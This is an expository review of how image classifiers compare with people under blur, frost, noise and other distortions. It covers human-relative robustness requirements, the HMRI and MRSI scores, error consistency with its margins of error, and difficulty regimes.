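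The images contain far more usable information than either people or ordinary models extract from them. Li and colleagues call the new scores an upper bound for normal models, but they also say more careful training might raise them, so the scores give a minimum estimate of the information left. The scores don't show that the object is still visible, and at the strongest level stickers cover about 92% of it on average. Li and colleagues think the retrained model probably relied on cues people don't use, and a model that had learned to guess "bird" from a few specks of sky would pass this check. As in 2018, training on the distortions lifted a model above the best people on all of them. The retrained model also beat the best model in the table on every distortion except Luminance Checkerboard, where it scored 97.8% and a model without that training scored 98.6%.

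### Do the best models beat the best people?

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. Their comparison picks the best of dozens of models, but EVA-02 alone beats the average person on all six distortions, so the result doesn't depend on switching between models. It still requires a very good model. Of the 16 vision models in the published breakdown, seven beat the average person's overall 47.0%, two of them by less than a point, and only four beat the best-person figure of 55.2%. GPT-4o fell just short of the best-person figure.

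The "best person" score of 55.2% is also the result of selection, and luck affects it more. It is the average of the best human score on each distortion, not the score of any one participant. The trial design implies that each participant worked on two distortions, with 300 images of each, so only about six people attempted any one distortion. A score of 58% on 300 images has a standard error of almost three percentage points, and the top scorer of six will often be someone who guessed well. Luck has almost no effect on the vision models' scores, which are based on 21,840 images per distortion. The comparison therefore disadvantages the models more than it appears to.

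The result varies more with the distortion than with the choice of model or person. On Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, the best people average 64.0% and EVA-02 63.3%, which is a tie given the uncertainty in the human scores. GPT-4o averages 51.1% on these three, below the average person's 55.1%. The models' overall lead comes from the other three distortions, where the gap reaches 40 points, so whether models lead, and by how much, depends on which distortions the benchmark includes. Li and colleagues chose distortions that were hard for models, which makes the models' success more impressive. They also set the top intensity at the point where either people or one particular vision transformer fell to chance. If people reach that point first on some distortion, the average over its five levels will favour models.

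Viewing time is a weaker explanation for people's lower accuracy than it was in 2021. People had 2.5 seconds per image, more than twelve times the earlier exposure and about as long as participants spent on rotated objects when they had no time limit. More time might still help on Mosaic, where people usually do better from further away but the chin rest kept everyone at 65 cm. It would be unlikely to close a gap of 30 points or more on Luminance Checkerboard.

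A more serious doubt is whether the distortions were equally new to every model. EVA-02 and the related EVA-G were trained partly by masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden patches of pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain the high scores on covered objects. Their results support this for Stickers, where the four models trained this way were the top four of the 16. But on Geometric Shapes, two of those four came last, with under 12%. Training with hidden patches may help with one kind of covering, but it can't fully explain the high scores.

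### Newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their LAION-C scores are a poor guide to current models. Two studies from 2026 test newer models on other tasks. In *DistortBench*, where the task is to name the distortion rather than the object, the human annotators' majority answer was right 65.7% of the time. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%. People's lead over the best model is uncertain, because the majority-answer score is based on only 233 images and could plausibly be as low as 59.4%. Individual annotators averaged 60.2%, slightly less than Qwen.

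Object recognition under blur allows a comparison over more years, because people were well ahead in 2018 and still ahead of the best models in 2021. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) gave the 2021 photographs to 14 models that take text and images, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For each model, Chen added up the accuracy it lost over the levels of blur and divided the total by what people lost. A model that lost 25 points where people lost 50 would score 0.5. Chen counted a model's loss as equal to people's if the ratio, including its margin of error, lay between 0.80 and 1.25.

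Seven of the 14 models met this standard, including all three mentioned above. At one intermediate level, people named 59% of the objects and Gemini named 61%. A second measure was the amount of blur at which accuracy falls halfway to chance. Four models matched people on this measure, and none tolerated more blur than people did.

On blur, current models lose accuracy about as fast as the four people tested, who saw each photograph for 200 ms. People might still be ahead if they had longer to look. Higher accuracy on blurred photographs is also possible, since the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on blur in 2018 beat people by a large margin.

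## How can the limits of human recognition become a pass-or-fail requirement?

Accuracy curves show whether people or classifiers are better at recognising frosted or blurred photographs, but they don't show whether a classifier is good enough to install in a car. Engineers need a requirement that states how much frost the classifier must handle and what counts as success. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the limit on human performance, with the rule that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's either.

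The rule covers much larger changes than the barely visible ones in a typical adversarial test. For example, a driver can often still see the car ahead through plainly visible frost on the windscreen.

### Measuring how much an image has changed

A tester could state the limit as a distortion setting, such as a blur radius, but the same setting affects different photographs differently. For example, extra brightness can reveal a car in a dark street but wash out one in bright sunlight. Some distortions also have several settings, and the effect of one depends on the others.

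Hu and colleagues therefore score the altered image itself. Their score, called visual change and written Δv, relies mainly on Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that image engineers use to predict how good a distorted picture looks to people. VIF estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the distorted picture, as a share of what the same viewer could extract from the original. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost, and a value above 1 means that the change improved the picture. A second formula, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, is infinite when people can't see the change at all. The score is

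- Δv = 0 if the change is invisible or VIF is above 1;
- Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise.

The scale runs from 0 to 1. In a poster on the work, Hu and colleagues show one scene with three amounts of frost. At 0.005 the frost is minimal, at 0.71 it is heavy but reasonable, and at 0.96 people can't recognise the scene.

### Two requirements

The first requirement is correctness preservation. If t_c is the largest visual change that leaves human accuracy intact, then

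accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t_c must be at least the accuracy on the originals.

To check this, the tester needs the true label of every image. The second requirement, prediction preservation, needs no true labels, because it only concerns whether the classifier gives the same answer before and after the change. With t_p as the matching limit for people's answers,

the share of answers kept at Δv ≤ t_p must be at least the share kept on the least altered images.

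The least altered images serve as the baseline because a classifier may change a few answers even after a faint alteration, so a target of 100% might be unattainable.

A classifier can meet either requirement and still have an obvious fault. Suppose it labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and adding frost makes it get 30 of those wrong and 30 of the others right. It preserves correctness because its accuracy is unchanged, but 60 of its answers are different. A classifier that answers "not a car" to everything would pass prediction preservation because its answer never changes.

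Both requirements also compare the classifier's results on altered photographs only with its own results on the originals. Hu and colleagues give a small example in which ResNet-50 correctly classifies a third of the originals and a third of the brightened versions, and so satisfies correctness preservation. A developer therefore has to set a separate minimum accuracy for unaltered photographs.

### From human answers to a limit

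To choose realistic distortions, Hu and colleagues started from a checklist of 1,470 ways computer vision can go wrong. They kept the 954 entries they could represent by changing a single image and selected eight transformations to match. About 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk then judged ImageNet photographs with and without these transformations. Participants saw each picture for 200 ms, as in the Tübingen protocol, but answered only "car" or "not car".

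Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs, and five people judged every picture, giving 80,000 answers. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, so the measure of human consistency compares answers from different people. Some of the changed answers are therefore ordinary disagreements between viewers.

The researchers sorted the altered pictures by visual change (Δv), divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. In each interval, they tested whether people were right significantly less often than on the originals. The limit t_c is the Δv at which a significant drop first appears. They found t_p, the limit for consistency, the same way, using the 5% of pictures with the least change as the baseline. Changes up to the limit are within the human-tolerated range.

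| Transformation | Limit for accuracy (t_c) | Limit for consistency (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the study's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

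The limits range from 0.48 to 0.98 across transformations, so Δv does not track the difficulty of recognition equally well for all of them. The same score can correspond to an easy picture under blur and a hard one under colour jitter. Each transformation therefore needs its own human experiment, or at least evidence that it affects human recognition similarly to one already tested.

The limits also depend on the image collection. On CIFAR-10, which has low-resolution pictures, the limit for frost falls to 0.61. Within ImageNet, Hu and colleagues re-estimated the human curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, and found no significant difference from the full set. This is only weak evidence that the curves are stable, because the full set contains both subsets, and they have at least a fifth of its pictures in common.

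### The frost requirement applied to ResNet-50

The path from human answers to a verdict on ResNet-50 runs as follows:

1. People's accuracy on frosted photographs drops significantly at a visual change of 0.84, and their consistency at 0.91.
2. The tester draws photographs from ImageNet's validation set and adds random amounts of frost, keeping only results within these limits.
3. ResNet-50 is right on 99.57% of the originals and 99.07% of the frosted versions up to 0.84, a shortfall of 0.50 percentage points.
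4. It keeps its answer on 99.11% of the frosted versions up to 0.91, against a target of 99.20%, a shortfall of 0.09 points.
5. To pass with 95% confidence, the shortfall plus 1.645 times its standard deviation must be zero or less. Both shortfalls are already above zero, so ResNet-50 fails both requirements.

None of the 13 models passed with 95% confidence. The six ImageNet models lost between 0.1 and 0.5 points of accuracy within the human-tolerated range, and the seven CIFAR-10 models lost between 0.8 and 8. The ImageNet models came closer on prediction preservation. In seven of 24 checks they preserved slightly more predictions than the target, but by too small a margin to count as a pass.

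The failures are weaker evidence against a model than they look, because a model fails unless the results show with enough confidence that it meets the requirement. For Gaussian noise, the drop in ResNet-50's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.61 points. With that much uncertainty, ResNet-50 would have had to score a full point higher on noisy images than on the originals, where it already scored 99.53%. It couldn't have passed, because that would have required an accuracy above 100%. Larger batches of test images would reduce the uncertainty.

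People, by contrast, are assumed to be unaffected until a drop in their accuracy is detectable, and the tolerated range extends to that point. Suppose people are right on 95% of the originals and an interval contains 100 answers. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects a drop only when 90 or fewer answers are right, so a fall to 91% would still count as no effect. ResNet-50 failed on frost because of a half-point difference. It would be fairer to allow the model a drop as large as the human experiment could have missed.

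However, a drop of half a percentage point in accuracy may hide a serious fault. The 13,000 car photographs that Hu and colleagues used in the human experiment equal about 1% of ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures. If cars made up the same share of the models' test images, a classifier that never answered "car" would be right 99% of the time, and a half-point drop could mean that a model had stopped recognising half of the cars. This share is likely, because the models scored over 99% even under heavy frost. A developer would need to count missed cars separately to see whether they caused the drop.

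### Two scores for the whole range

A pass-or-fail limit counts a near miss the same as any other failure and leaves out corruption beyond the range people tolerate. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead compare models with people across the full range, from no visible change to complete loss of the picture. They tested 14 corruptions on 7,718 participants, who saw each image for 200 ms and chose among the 16 Tübingen categories.

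For each corruption they draw a curve of accuracy against visual change v, one for people, s_h(v), and one for each model, s_m(v). The area under a curve is the average accuracy over the whole range. Two scores compare the curves. The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) measures how much of human performance the model reproduces:

HMRI = 1 − ∫ max(0, s_h(v) − s_m(v)) dv / ∫ s_h(v) dv

The model robustness superiority index (MRSI) measures how far the model exceeds people:

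MRSI = ∫ max(0, s_m(v) − s_h(v)) dv / ∫ s_m(v) dv

All the integrals run from 0 to 1. An HMRI of 1 means that the model is at least as accurate as people at every level, and an MRSI of 0 means that it is never more accurate. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on the milder half of the range and 50% on the harsher half, while a model scores 80% and 60%. Both average 70%, so a single average would not show the differences between them. People lead by 0.10 over the milder half, an area of 0.05, so HMRI is 1 − 0.05/0.70, or 0.93. The model leads by 0.10 over the harsher half, so MRSI is 0.05/0.70, or 0.07. The same formulas work for consistency, with the share of unchanged answers in place of accuracy.

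Shen and colleagues tested 21 models, and none matched human accuracy over the whole range of visual change. The gap was largest for blur. On Gaussian noise, three models were at least as consistent as people at every level, and more accurate than people once visual change exceeded 0.85. Vision transformers came closest to people overall.

The published scores for a standard ResNet-50 show how large the gap can be. The study does not report the human averages in this table, but they follow from its other figures and the two formulas.

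| Corruption | People, average accuracy | ResNet-50 | HMRI | ResNet-50 after retraining | HMRI after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 84% | 53.2% | 0.64 | 69.4% | 0.83 |
| Glass blur | 82% | 46.8% | 0.57 | 64.7% | 0.77 |
| Frost | 81% | 42.9% | 0.52 | 57.5% | 0.69 |

The retraining used only about 12,000 ImageNet photographs with corruptions from the test, so the gains may not carry over to other corruptions.

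Shen and colleagues conclude that models trail people by more than earlier studies had found, whereas Li and colleagues found that the best models match or beat the best people on LAION-C. Part of the difference comes from the choice of images and scores. Much of the range of changes in Shen's study is easy for people, while LAION-C's distortions are hard for them. HMRI is also strict, because a model's lead over people on badly damaged images cannot make up for even a small deficit on mildly damaged ones.

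### What fixed severity levels miss

ImageNet-C applies each corruption at five preset strengths. To measure how much of the visible range these strengths cover, Shen and colleagues divided the Δv scale into 40 intervals and counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the scale for brightness, 44% for frost and 33% for motion blur. Sampling the settings at random raised these figures to 100%, 100% and 97%.

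Leaving out part of the range of visual change can affect which model looks better. Nearly all of ImageNet-C's images with Gaussian noise have a visual change above 0.5, so the benchmark gives almost no information about mild noise. Two versions of a model called NoisyMix score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but one is clearly better over the full range. For another pair of models, trained on pictures with altered textures, the ranking reverses when the full range is tested.

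Hu and colleagues had already found such reversals on CIFAR-10-C, the equivalent benchmark for small images. Of seven models tested under JPEG compression, the one that ranked first on the benchmark came fifth on correctness preservation. The second-ranked model also came second on correctness preservation but last on prediction preservation, so it preserved its accuracy better than its individual predictions.

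Random sampling also leaves gaps. Shot noise, which imitates the graininess of photographs taken in poor light, grows exponentially stronger as its setting increases, so few randomly chosen settings produce a faint effect. Even the new test images cover only 59% of the scale for shot noise. A fitted curve fills the gap, so the scores for mild shot noise are partly estimates.

Curves over the full range also show which corruptions have similar effects on people. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the human curves for four kinds of noise, or between those for five kinds of blur. The four kinds of noise include uniform and impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise, which supports an earlier guess by Geirhos and colleagues that people cope equally well with both. The type of noise does affect models' performance, which at high noise levels was better with uniform than with Gaussian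 noise.

This similarity could save time on human experiments. Shen and colleagues suggest showing people pairs of images and asking whether both have the same corruption. If people can't tell the corruptions apart, the tester reuses the existing human curve. They estimate that this check takes about five minutes instead of five and a half hours. It would miss corruptions that look different but are equally hard for people.

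### Does the score track what people can recognise?

VIF predicts how good a picture looks, which differs from how much a viewer can recognise in it. Rouse, Hemami and colleagues (2011) measured the two separately in *Estimating the usefulness of distorted natural images*. On their usefulness scale, 0 is the point at which people can just recognise the content, and 100 matches the original. Pictures that people rated as middling in quality scored anywhere from 21 to 115 for usefulness. Removing broad areas of light and shade, for instance, made a picture look much worse but hardly less useful, as long as the outlines survived.

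Even so, VIF was among the best predictors of usefulness in their tests, because it gives little weight to that kind of loss. This makes VIF a better-supported choice for Hu and colleagues than its original purpose would suggest. The evidence is narrow, however, since all the distorted pictures came from nine photographs, most with one or two conspicuous objects.

*Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) examined pictures taken by blind people, many of them badly focused, lit or framed. Automatic quality scores for the recognisable and unrecognisable pictures overlapped heavily. Those scores came from formulas that need no clean original, so the result isn't direct evidence against VIF, which does need one. A camera behind a frosted windscreen has no frost-free copy of the scene, so testers can calculate Δv only for frost they add themselves.

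Shen and colleagues restrict their method to changes in pixel values, such as blur, noise and colour, because VIF is unsuited to geometric changes such as rotation. A single score for the whole image also gives little information about where the damage is. Two pictures could have nearly the same score even if frost covers the car in one and empty sky in the other.

Researchers can avoid the formula by measuring recognition directly. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, participants watched pictures emerge from extreme blur or noise, and the researchers recorded the level of blur or noise at which each person named the right category. This method has its own bias, because people who start with a very degraded picture tend to cling to a wrong first guess, as Bruner and Potter found in older work that Rouse and colleagues cite. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Do machines fail like humans?*,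 instead arrange images on a scale of how difficult people find them.

### Is ordinary human performance a high enough bar?

The limits in Hu's study come from an easy yes-or-no question, which Hu and colleagues chose to save money. A viewer may still be able to recognise a car through frost long after losing the details that make it an ambulance. If people had to name the type of vehicle, they would probably tolerate less frost, and the requirement would cover a narrower range. Hu and colleagues present the limits as valid only for the yes-or-no task.

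A driving system also has to locate the car. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, extends the method to this task by setting separate requirements for finding objects and for naming them. Two detectors had the same average precision, 0.39, at detecting people in photographs, so a developer could not choose between them on that measure alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first satisfied the requirement for finding people to a degree of 0.77 and the requirement for naming them to 0.84, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73.

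Both requirements in the 2022 study are averages, so a classifier can pass despite a few dangerous failures if it succeeds on thousands of easy images. Hu and colleagues also sample the distortion settings evenly, though they acknowledge that real conditions differ, since heavy snow matters less in the tropics. *Deep Learning Automation Risk* (2024), a study of systems that detect excavators, recommends scoring subsets of the data separately. In a frost test, a classifier could pass or fail separately on emergency vehicles and on images near the limit of human recognition. Each subset would need enough images to give a reliable result, but a pass would not guarantee the right answer for any particular car.

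The 200 ms viewing time makes the requirement even easier to pass, since a driver can look at a doubtful shape for longer and watch it move. People with more time could probably recognise objects through more frost, so the classifier would have to as well. For a safety requirement, the better human standard is what careful viewers can recognise under the conditions of the job.

Even that would be a minimum, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Their frost requirement doesn't cover visual changes above 0.84, where people begin to make mistakes and a more capable classifier would be most useful. Some models already beat people on heavily damaged images, so a regulator could reasonably demand better than human performance there. It could also require the car to slow down or stop when its camera images are too poor. The regulator can't derive either demand from the human-tolerated range, because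 the data behind that range show when people start to fail but not how much harm their failures cause.

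## Do models make mistakes on the same images as people?

If a person and a classifier each recognise 80 of 100 blurred photographs, they have the same accuracy, but they may have missed the same 20 photographs or completely different ones. If the classifier fails only on photographs that people also miss, the blur has probably removed information that both needed. If it fails on photographs that people recognise easily, it has a weakness that the accuracy figure doesn't show.

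To find out whether models make mistakes on the same images as people, researchers have to compare their answers image by image. The source label determines whether each answer is right, so these comparisons test people alongside models rather than using human judgement as the standard.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. High accuracy inflates it. As *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* points out, two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never make the same mistake. Error consistency corrects for this:

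error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two observers would agree if their errors were independent. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The score compares observed agreement with expected agreement using Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for agreement between two raters, applied here to whether each answer is right. A score of 1 means that both observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance.

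Suppose the results for the 100 blurred photographs are these:

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The person and the model are both right on 68 photographs and both wrong on 8, so observed agreement is 0.76. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the photographs and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so expected agreement is 0.68. Error consistency is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

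The highest possible score depends on the two accuracies. Suppose a better model makes only five mistakes, all on photographs that the person also got wrong. The model and the person are both right on 80 photographs and both wrong on five, so observed agreement is 0.85. Expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. The score is therefore 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35, which is the highest that a model with 95% accuracy can get against this person.

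| Model's accuracy | Highest possible score against a person with 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a better model. A model with 80% accuracy that shares 12 of the person's 20 mistakes scores 0.50, but it also fails on eight photographs that the person recognised. The model with 95% accuracy recognises every photograph that the person did, yet it scores only 0.35. Error consistency measures how closely a model resembles people. An engineer who only needs the model to succeed wherever people do should instead count the photographs that the person got right and the model got wrong.

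### The score as a rate of copying

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain error consistency using a hypothetical model that copies a person's successes and failures on a random share of the images. On the rest, the model's successes and failures are independent of the person's. If the model and the person have the same accuracy, error consistency equals the share of images on which the model copies.

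In the first example, a score of 0.25 corresponds to copying on 25 photographs, of which the person gets 20 right and five wrong. On the other 75, chance alone would make both right on 48 and both wrong on three. Adding these gives the 68 and the eight in the table. (Real models don't copy anyone's answers, so this is only a way to read the number.)

When the accuracies differ, the score is the copied share multiplied by a correction factor:

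(1 − expected agreement between the person and an equally accurate observer) / (1 − expected agreement between the person and the model)

For the model with 95% accuracy, the factor is 0.32 / 0.23, or 1.39. Its score of 0.35 therefore also corresponds to copying on 25% of the photographs, even though the other model has a different score.

If the person is right exactly half the time, the factor is always 1, so every model's score equals its copied share. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models of different accuracy on images where people score 50%. This makes scores easier to interpret, but accurate models' scores are still limited. If the person is right half the time, a model with 95% accuracy can copy them on at most 10% of the images, so it can't score above 0.10. Klein and colleagues also suggest a human accuracy of about 75% as a practical target, partly to keep participants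 motivated, so an experimenter has to compromise between the two recommendations.

### How many images a reliable score needs

A few shared mistakes can change the score a lot. If the person and the model in the first example had both missed ten photographs instead of eight, with the same accuracies, the score would have been 0.38 and not 0.25. Researchers nevertheless used to report error consistency without any margin of error. Klein and colleagues calculate one by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data already collected:

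1. Draw 100 photographs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep both observers' results for each.
2. Calculate error consistency for this new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

For the first example, the range would be roughly 0.03 to 0.47, so the model could resemble the person very little or quite closely. With 1,000 photographs and the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 0.18 to 0.32.

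Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer. In their simulations with a true score of 0.5, estimates from 400 trials still spanned a range of about 0.2, roughly as large as the difference between human pairs and human-model pairs in the Tübingen group's 2021 study. Very high and very low accuracies also pull the estimates down. For example, if one observer happens to make no mistakes in a resampled set, the score for that set is 0 regardless of what the other did.

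As described, the procedure resamples images but not people, so the range doesn't account for how the mistakes might differ with four other participants. This is a real concern because only four people took part.

### What the Tübingen comparisons found

In 2020, Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced error consistency, a measure for comparing people with networks. They found that standard networks tend to fail on the same images as one another. The 2021 study extended the comparison to its 52 models and 17 image sets.

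On sketches, most models made very similar mistakes, whatever their architecture or training method, while people formed a separate group. Some models trained on very large image collections, especially CLIP and SWSL, fell between the two groups. A few agreed more with people than with standard networks, which no earlier model had done.

Why would such different networks fail on the same images? Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, such as recognising an object by its background. They tested two predictions of this idea, and both held:

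- Two networks with the same architecture but very different training images agree less than two different architectures trained on the same images.
- A standard ResNet-50 agrees more with a vision transformer, which is free to use the whole picture, than with BagNet-9, a network that can only use tiny patches.

Averaged over all 17 sets, people agreed with one another more than any model agreed with people. CLIP came closest. Among the other models, accuracy was a poor predictor of consistency with people. Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 models but among the ten least consistent with people. The model with the strongest adversarial training got only half of the images right but had the fifth-highest consistency.

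More accurate models made mistakes more like people's on the five image sets where people still did better than models, such as sketches and blurred photographs, but not on the other twelve.

The limits on the score may explain part of this pattern. The highest possible score rises as a model's accuracy approaches human accuracy, and falls if the model then overtakes people. Klein and colleagues found many comparisons in the 2021 data in which the two accuracies were so far apart that only a low score was possible. Two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a model, so human pairs can reach higher scores. Leaving out the mismatched comparisons would be unfair, because each model would then be tested on a different set of images.

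### Which of these results survive the margins of error?

Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 scores 10,000 times with resampled images. People still agreed more with each other than models did with people, so the main finding holds. But each model's range of scores overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data can't show which of two adjacent models is more like people.

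Larger differences in rank are more reliable. Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with each resampled one using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It averaged 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs kept their order and 6% switched. (Klein and colleagues describe this as an 88% chance of keeping the order, but 0.88 is the difference between the two shares.)

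Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain in activity and behaviour, also uses the same human data. It doesn't store the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues simulated them from the published scores, assuming a plausible accuracy for each model. A version of CLIP came first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

Error consistency scores on newer benchmarks need the same caution. Li and colleagues reported them for LAION-C, again without margins of error. With only about 300 images per participant for each distortion, a score based on one participant could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. Averaging over several participants reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

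### A scale of difficulty based on human accuracy

An average over all levels of distortion combines easy images, on which people make too few mistakes to compare, with images that nobody can recognise, on which everyone is guessing. The distortion settings don't help to separate the two, because a blur radius and a noise level are in different units. Xu and colleagues therefore arranged 14 of the Tübingen group's image sets on a common scale of how much each distortion lowers human accuracy.

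They first convert accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 100%. The difficulty score is then

(average logit on the distorted images − average logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images.

On undistorted images, the average logit was 2.14 (89.5% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers human accuracy to 75% (a logit of 1.10) therefore has a score of (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28 = −3.7. The score is −7.6 at 50% accuracy and about −17 for random guessing among 16 categories.

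A statistical clustering method divided the scores into four groups:

| Regime | Effect on people |
|---|---|
| Reference | Little or no loss of accuracy |
| Near | Moderate loss |
| Far | Large loss, but recognition still above chance |
| Extreme | Accuracy at chance |

The regime names describe how far a condition is from ordinary images for people, not how far it is from a model's training data. Few of the tested distortions fell in the far regime, so its boundaries are the least certain. The scale applies to whole conditions rather than single pictures, so even a heavily blurred set may include a bird with an unmistakable outline.

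Human mistakes fit this scale fairly well. Xu and colleagues compared which categories people confused under different distortions, and found that confusions were more alike between conditions of similar difficulty than between conditions with the same type of distortion. The effect of difficulty was nearly four times as large as that of distortion type (0.60 standard deviations against 0.16). People can therefore make similar mistakes on pictures that look very different, such as one that is blurred and one reduced to edges. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the similarity among easy conditions may be due to chance, because people make few mistakes there.

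In the near regime, people agree to about the same extent under every distortion. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion mostly affects pictures that were already hard, which are the same for everyone. Agreement falls in the far regime, where mistakes depend more on the individual viewer. It almost disappears in the extreme regime, and Xu and colleagues leave those images out of their comparison of models.

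### Agreement between people as a ceiling

A model's agreement score of 0.25 could be good or bad, depending on how well people agree about the same images. Xu and colleagues therefore divide each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other. If a model scores 0.20 under a distortion where two people typically score 0.40, its ratio is 0.5. Xu and colleagues call human agreement an upper bound for models, and on average none of the 31 models they tested came near it.

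Error consistency between people is a useful reference point, but a model's consistency with people can exceed it. Suppose three people each get 80 of 100 photographs right. All three miss the same ten hard ones, and each misses another ten that the others recognise. Any two of them have an error consistency of 0.38. A model that misses only the ten hard photographs would score 0.62 with each person, because it makes only the mistakes that all three share.

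The 31 models belonged to three families: convolutional networks such as ResNet, which build up an image from small neighbouring regions; vision transformers; and vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP, which train on images paired with text. The order of the families depended on difficulty:

| Regime | Order of agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Near | Vision-language models and convolutional networks ahead of vision transformers |
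| Far | Vision-language models and vision transformers ahead of convolutional networks |

(The study's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and vision transformers, but the results and the abstract both support the one given here.)

Xu and colleagues attribute the change to the visual features each family of models uses. Convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, which survives mild distortion but disappears under severe distortion. Vision transformers depend less on texture, so they may still be able to use the coarse shapes that people use.

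Differences in accuracy are another possible explanation. Error consistency penalises a model for being much more or much less accurate than people. Vision transformers were typically more accurate than convolutional networks on the easiest images, which may also have lowered the transformers' scores under mild distortion. Under severe blur and noise, the scores of convolutional networks fell almost to zero. If people are right half the time and a network has dropped to chance, the highest possible score is 0.13. The near-zero scores may therefore mainly reflect the networks' inability to recognise the images. Dividing by human agreement doesn't correct for this, because two people rarely differ so much in accuracy.

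The models in the study are also fairly old. They include CLIP and BLIP but none of the multimodal models that Chen tested in 2026.

### Do they give the same wrong answer?

Two observers can both miss a photograph of a bird, one by answering "airplane" and the other by answering "bottle". Error consistency treats this as agreement. Xu and colleagues add a second measure, misclassification agreement, which uses only the images that both observers got wrong and compares the labels they gave. It has the same form as error consistency:

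misclassification agreement = (share of identical wrong answers − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

If two observers misclassify the same 40 photographs and give the same wrong answer on 16 of them, the observed share of matching errors is 0.40. If chance would produce a share of 0.10, the score is (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.33. The share expected by chance depends on how often each observer uses each label, so occasional matches add little to the score of a network that answers "bottle" to nearly everything.

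The two measures can give different results. At low contrast, people largely agreed on which photographs they could recognise but gave different wrong answers for the rest. A faint picture may contain too little to suggest any particular object. One of the eidolon distortions, which warp the image, had the opposite effect in the near regime. People agreed less about which pictures were hard, but when two people were wrong about the same picture, they often named the same wrong object. The warping presumably made some pictures look like something else.

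Under mild distortion, several models came close to human levels of misclassification agreement, although their error consistency was lower than people's. Some pictures therefore mislead people and models in the same way. But misclassification agreement becomes unreliable when mistakes are rare. In the first example, the person and the model had only eight missed photographs in common, so one more matching answer would change the share of identical answers by 12.5 percentage points.

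### Confusions that run in one direction

A classifier might label many birds "airplane" and hardly any airplanes "bird". *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) studied such one-way confusions in the Tübingen group's 2018 data. If an observer answers "airplane" to 30% of birds and "bird" to 5% of airplanes, the difference for that pair is 0.25.

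The 16 categories form 120 pairs. Caglar and colleagues measured breadth (the share of pairs with any difference between the two directions) and strength (the average size of the difference in those pairs).

| Observers | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.042 |
| All networks together | 0.54 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on a single distortion | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on a mixture of distortions | 0.58 | 0.025 |

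For most pairs of categories, people mistake one for the other slightly more often than the reverse. Networks show this imbalance in fewer pairs, but it is more than three times as strong. This fits the earlier observation that ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost every very noisy image. However, the most common wrong answer changed from one distortion to another, more so for networks than for people.

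Training on distorted images weakened the one-way confusions but did not make them more like people's. The networks in the last two rows did not differ significantly from people on a measure of overall asymmetry, which combines breadth and strength. This match is misleading, because the separate figures show that the networks' confusions cover fewer pairs than people's and are weaker.

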